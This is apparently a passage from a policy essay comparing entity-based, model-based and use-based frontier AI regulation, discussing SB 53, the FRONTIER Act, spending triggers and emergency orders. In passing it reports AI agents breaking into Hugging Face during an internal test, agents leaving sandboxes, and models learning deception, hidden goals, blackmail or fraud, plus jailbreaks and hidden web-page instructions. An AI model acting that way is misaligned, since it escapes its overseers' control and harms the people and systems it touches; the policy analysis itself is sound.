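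The steps before an emergency order are more likely to cause delay than the order itself. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, and a developer has the same time to report an incident. OpenAI's agents could do a great deal in three days. An emergency order is therefore better suited to preventing a release or ending a risky internal use than to interrupting an attack. The lab's own staff have to interrupt an attack, and a regulator can only check beforehand that they have the authority and means to do so.

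Political misuse is a more serious worry than it was a year ago. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. Section 8 would improve on that by requiring the Secretary to give reasons, describe any corrective action that could remove the risk, and tell Congress within three days. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that federal officials could restrict a frontier model on these grounds only through section 8. A lab could sue over an order that bypassed the section, but an official who cited a different reason, such as espionage, could argue that section 8 didn't apply.

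The provisional order is the easiest part to abuse. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. A Secretary could stop a launch for 45 days on weak evidence and then let the order lapse. The bill bars a second provisional order on the same facts, but by then a competitor might have taken the lab's customers. To avoid that, the lab might make an unrelated concession in the first week. Letting a court review a provisional order after seven to ten days would make such abuse much harder. It would do little harm in a real emergency, because the order would stay in force while the judge read the evidence.

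An official can also misuse the power to stop a model by not using it, for instance to protect a lab friendly to the administration. The FRONTIER Act's reports to Congress would cover the Secretary's orders and the disputes over them, but they wouldn't have to mention a verifier's referral that the Secretary ignored. Congress could fix this by requiring the Secretary to answer every referral in writing within a few days and to send a copy of the answer to the committees that receive the orders.

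## Risks that rules on the technology do not reach

If an engineer sold a lab's best training method to a foreign government, the lab's models would not change, so no inspection or test of them would reveal the theft. Cases like this are one of the main reasons Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier law to cover large developers instead of particular models.

### The case for regulating the company

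Ball and Ramakrishnan give three examples of failures that a rule on models would not address. A developer might guard a powerful algorithmic secret badly, allowing a foreign adversary to steal it and build its own models. It might vet its staff carelessly, allowing an insider to sabotage its safety systems. Or it might quietly abolish an internal control it had set up to prevent such failures.

Of these risks, current legislation deals best with a lab abandoning a safety control. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework and to publish any material change to it within 30 days, with a justification. A company that secretly dropped a control described in its framework would therefore break the law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House, has similar provisions. But the security provisions in both texts mention only model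 weights, so neither expressly requires a lab to protect its research methods or to report their theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous algorithms would be hard to describe in advance, and that listing them in a law might itself reveal secrets.

Other dangers come from how a company uses and combines its models. A hundred small models working in parallel may be more dangerous than one large model, even if each is far below the compute threshold. If a lab uses a model to trade on financial markets, the risk also depends on the trading strategy, the other software involved and the people in charge. A badly behaved model that helps train its successors, or watches for intruders, can spread its faults to systems that passed their own tests.

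Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that labs update their models' weights almost weekly. A rule on the firm could cover its research practices and all of its models, including those it uses only internally. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht also wants policy to focus on the companies that build models and on who controls data and compute.

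Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drugs to explain when it makes sense to regulate the company. American regulators supervise many banks as institutions, with requirements that depend on features such as size, but they approve drugs one by one. A drug takes years to develop, and once it ships, nothing the company does will normally make it more dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, so a failure in its processes can quickly make a safe product risky.

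A hosted model resembles the bank. Hundreds of millions of people may use it, and its safety depends on how well the lab keeps up with new jailbreaks and instructions that attackers hide in web pages. The comparison works less well for published weights, because the developer's later conduct has little effect on copies already downloaded. Regulators also mix the two approaches. Drug regulators inspect factories, and consumer law covers particular financial products.

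Regulation of the company can be light or strict, and Ball and Ramakrishnan describe several options without choosing among them. A light law would require the company to disclose risky activities. A stricter one could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board. The strictest version they mention would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and constant inspections.

### A trigger of $1 billion a year

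Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Research counts if it is intended to produce advanced models, trained on broad data, that could foreseeably handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at a human level or above. A carmaker that spends $2 billion on self-driving software would therefore probably not be covered. Legislators could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine the two measures.

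The main advantage is stability. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025, and they expect this group to change much more slowly than its models. A high threshold also exempts start-ups and lets a small regulator concentrate on a few companies.

California's law contains useful criteria for judging a spending trigger. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, favouring definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Developers can apply a spending trigger before training because they know their budgets in advance, but it does less well on simplicity and verification. Suppose a company spends $3 billion in a year on data centres that both train models and serve customers. If it attributes 30 percent of the cost to research, it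 has spent $900 million and stays outside the law. At 40 percent, it has spent $1.2 billion and is covered. Auditors would have to decide how much of the cost counts as research, much as they would have to decide which operations belong in a compute count.

The definition of spending can also create bad incentives. The U.S. House of Representatives bill uses spending to sort developers into tiers, and it counts money spent on security and evaluation. A lab just below a tier's threshold could stay there by running fewer safety tests. A drafter could avoid this by excluding those costs, though labs might then label ordinary research as safety work.

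### What a spending trigger misses

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, argues that thresholds based on a developer's characteristics can miss a company like DeepSeek while covering large firms that are only exploring AI.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how large the first gap could be. Its main training run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations would take about 2.3 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed. At $4 per chip-hour, that is about $9 million. The company also had to pay for staff, experiments and failed runs, but even a hundred times the cost of that run would be less than $1 billion. This doesn't favour the American compute threshold, however, because DeepSeek-V3 is far below that too.

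If a foreign developer publishes its model's weights, an American regulator may be unable to see the developer's accounts or collect a fine. A compute threshold has the same problem if its duties fall on the developer. But a technology-based rule can also apply to the model itself, for example by ordering an American website to remove the files or barring a power company from using the model.

A spending trigger can also cover work that poses little danger. A large retailer might spend $1.5 billion on a general assistant that turns out to be mediocre. Complying with a light disclosure law would waste some staff time, but if the law required annual audits and continuous outside assessment, the retailer would have good reason to complain, and the regulator would have fewer people to watch the developers actually at the frontier.

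### Splitting the company

A developer could try to stay under the spending limit by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to deal with this:

- Courts can "pierce the veil" of a sham company and hold its owners responsible.
- Bankruptcy judges can pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- Labour law can treat closely linked businesses as one employer.
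- Banking regulators look at which companies are under common control.

They also expect evasion to be obvious, because so few companies could plausibly be at the frontier.

California's law follows this approach by adding the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, "directly or indirectly". The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions only control "through an intermediary". Suppose a lab spends $1.6 billion over 36 months, half of it through a subsidiary it owns directly. Read literally, the bill doesn't treat the two as affiliates, so each has spent $800 million, less than the $1 billion needed to count as a large developer. A court would probably reject that reading, but Congress could remove the doubt by copying California's definition.

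Genuine partnerships are harder to deal with than sham ones. Two independently owned labs could each spend $700 million a year and share everything they learn. Because neither controls the other, the usual tests of control would leave both below Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger, although each benefits from $1.4 billion of research. A regulator would probably notice the arrangement, as Ball and Ramakrishnan predict, but would need a rule on joint research to act on it.

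Corporate structure can affect duties as well as triggers. California prohibits a "frontier developer", meaning whoever trained the model, from retaliating against whistleblowers. An affiliate that employed the safety staff could argue that the prohibition did not apply to it. The staff could still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they reported a legal violation, but perhaps not if they reported a danger that broke no law.

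### If dangerous abilities spread

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede a more serious weakness, which is that regulating the largest companies might not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons. They still think it would be necessary, because the most capable models would pose risks of their own, such as sophisticated deception during training. But they admit they have no very good answer to the risks from models behind the frontier.

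If only a manageable number of smaller firms had the dangerous models, a second entity-based law could cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Governments could restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are most confident about making critical infrastructure more resistant to attack, which would probably require defenders to use frontier models.

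California's legislators similarly admitted in the findings of SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. That day seems fairly close for cyberattacks, judging by how well Zhipu's open-weight model builds exploits.

### Rules on use

Use-based rules don't depend on who trained a model or how much it cost, so they can apply to small models and foreign ones. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares a careful driver in a large pickup truck at 10 miles an hour with an inexperienced teenager in a small Fiat at 90. The teenager is more dangerous, and both must obey the same speed limit. Similarly, a small model that makes medical decisions can do more harm than a large one in a research lab.

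Frazier and Reddie's proposal relies heavily on technical information about training data. They would have labs disclose what their data cover, where the data came from and how recent they are, so that an industry body or government centre could rate a model for particular uses. A model trained on medical literature from North American hospitals, for example, may give unreliable answers about patients in rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. Compute could still trigger closer scrutiny. Even if the case for regulating use is strong, regulators may therefore need some rules on the technology.

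Texas's HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025, shows how broadly a use-based law can apply. It would have covered developers, distributors and business users of AI, except small businesses. It would have required them to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. At least a dozen states considered bills with the same basic framework.

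The trouble was the definition of a decision, which covered anything that could materially affect access and so included many small steps before the final choice. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an employer that advertises a job on social media. The site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, so the employer might have needed an impact assessment just for posting it. Using a language model to draft the job description could have had the same result. The employer in their example is a small business, which the bill would have exempted, but a larger one would have faced this problem.

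Critics of HB 1709 worry that its paperwork would discourage companies from adopting AI, or make senior managers approve every use. This is a good objection to the bill's wording, but a narrower law could cover only the final decision on a loan or a job. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) identifies a deeper problem. Policymakers developed many of their tools for systems that make predictions, and newer models need different tools because they are more general.

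A use-based law, however it is worded, cannot deal well with dangers that arise in training. A model may learn to deceive its developer long before it has any customers. By the time a bank or hospital uses it, the tendency is in the weights, and the user has little chance of finding or removing it. The user may even be the victim if the model attempts blackmail or fraud. OpenAI's July incident involved no customer, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test inside the lab.

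The FRONTIER Act leaves states free to regulate the companies and people who use AI, for example under civil rights or consumer law. That division is sensible because a state can punish a discriminatory hiring decision without knowing how the developer trained the model, but it can't expect the employer to check the model for hidden goals.

### Which duties concern the technology

Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) argues that debates about AI risk too often treat AI as a single object, when different interventions apply to different layers. One way to separate the layers is to sort the duties in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. In the table below, a duty concerns technology if an inspector could check it mainly by examining a model or the machines that run it, and conduct if the inspector would have to look at what people in the company do.

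| Duty | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Technology |
| Test models against capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | Technology |
| Review the results before release or internal use | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Explain how the lab secures unreleased weights | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | Yes | Both |
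| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Summarise risks from internal use | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Make no false statements about risk | Yes | Only in certain filings | Both |
| Adopt internal governance practices | Yes | Yes | Conduct |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No | Conduct |
| Register and name major owners | No | Yes | Conduct |

Weight security is the easiest mixed duty to turn into a purely technical one. A law could require encryption and limit how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights, and an inspector could test both without interviewing anyone. The lab would lose little, but technical limits can't stop an authorised engineer from taking a bribe, so it would still need to vet its staff.

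The review before release could be replaced by a rule requiring any model above a certain score to have filters that block a certain share of harmful requests. Both laws currently let each developer set its own capability thresholds, so the state would have to choose the numbers. The rule would also leave out the judgment of people who notice something the tests don't measure. Anthropic relied on such judgment when it decided that Mythos 5.1 could not replace top weapons specialists, and that judgment would be difficult to express as a score.

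A technical version of the safety framework would be a statutory list of tests and safeguards for every model. This would prevent a lab from writing itself an easy plan, but it would not establish who responds when something unexpected happens. A lab can also revise its framework as soon as it learns something, while a legislature may take years to change a list.

Incident reporting might improve in one respect, because software could notify the regulator automatically whenever somebody copies weights without permission or an agent leaves its sandbox. OpenAI's monitoring alarm of 27 June, for example, could have gone straight to officials. But officials would also receive many false alarms, and the software would miss any incident its designers had not anticipated. People would still have to explain what happened and why.

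When a lab uses a model internally, the law could limit which systems the model may reach and require logs that it can't alter. Direct limits like these are arguably stronger than a description of the risk. But the logs wouldn't show whether engineers still check the model's code before they run it, or whether a junior employee dares to stop an expensive experiment.

The ban on false statements could become a requirement that a model perform as its report describes. If a developer reports that its filters block 99 percent of harmful requests, an inspector can measure the rate. This requirement would cover careless errors as well as lies, whereas SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. It would not cover false claims about the company itself, such as that a safety committee approved a release when the committee never met. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially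 false statements about whether they follow their frameworks, but the FRONTIER Act penalises developers for false statements only in particular filings, such as model reports, registration statements and the reports that very large developers file after an outside assessment. A false claim about the framework at a press conference would not in itself violate the FRONTIER Act.

Rules on the technology cannot protect whistleblowers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* explains that existing protections often cover only reports of illegal acts, so an employee who reports that a lab ignored its own safety policy might have no protection. SB 53 largely closes this gap for large developers by making it illegal for them to violate their frameworks. It also protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law.

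If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates. But the special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who finds a problem by chance, or a contractor who tests models, may not qualify.

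This section of California's law would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because it bans retaliation and the bill overrides only state duties on developers' disclosures, audits and incident reports. The bill could still weaken the section indirectly by displacing much of SB 53's safety chapter, since a violation of that chapter is one of the two things employees may report.

### Combining the two

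A law can use a technical trigger to impose duties on the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that has trained at least one model with 10²⁶ operations or at least $100 million of computing. The duties could include guarding research methods, screening staff and testing smaller models. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a reasonable intermediate step, although it still has the problems of counting compute.

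SB 53's whistleblower section applies to companies that train a frontier model, but it protects reports about any of those companies' foundation models. If a lab distilled a dangerous model with only 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the safety framework might not cover the model, but the law would still protect a safety employee who reported the danger. The law could have extended its testing duties in the same way.

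The reverse approach uses a company's size to trigger technical duties. A lab that spent over $1 billion a year would have to disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. Between these reports, it would have to disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious new risk. Nobody would have to decide whether an update was a "new model", because the duty would apply either way. Ball and Ramakrishnan would take a similar approach to model specs, which describe how a model should behave. Every public model would need an up-to-date spec, and the lab could write a single spec for all of them or several separate ones.

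Company size can also determine who faces penalties. Under SB 53, every frontier developer has to publish model reports and report incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties, so the state can't fine a small lab that fails to do so.

According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), such proposals usually use a threshold to select models for regulation, then set requirements for both the models and the organisation's security and governance. How accurate the threshold has to be depends on those requirements. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends crude cost and compute thresholds for duties such as registration, because a mistake does little harm, but calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before a law restricts deployment.

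Five invented cases show what different combinations would cover.

| Case | 10²⁶ operations; duties on that model | $1 billion a year; duties on the whole company | Either trigger; duties on the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large lab sells a distilled model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| A thief takes a large lab's research methods | Missed | Covered | Covered |
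| A lab spends $600 million a year and trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| A retailer spends $1.5 billion on a mediocre assistant, using 5 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A small firm spends $10 million teaching a mid-sized open-weight model to hack | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The either-or trigger covers the most companies, including the retailer, which probably doesn't need much supervision. The law could reduce the burden by requiring the retailer only to register and file test results, with heavier duties if the results are worrying. The FRONTIER Act instead applies its heavier duties only to companies that meet the compute, revenue and spending tests together. That exempts the retailer, but also a well-funded lab with no revenue.

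None of the combinations covers the small firm. A capability trigger could, but only after someone had tested the model and found the capability. If the firm had already published the weights, duties on the firm would do little to control the copies. Use-based rules could punish an attacker who used a copy, and stronger defences could make the attack less likely to succeed.
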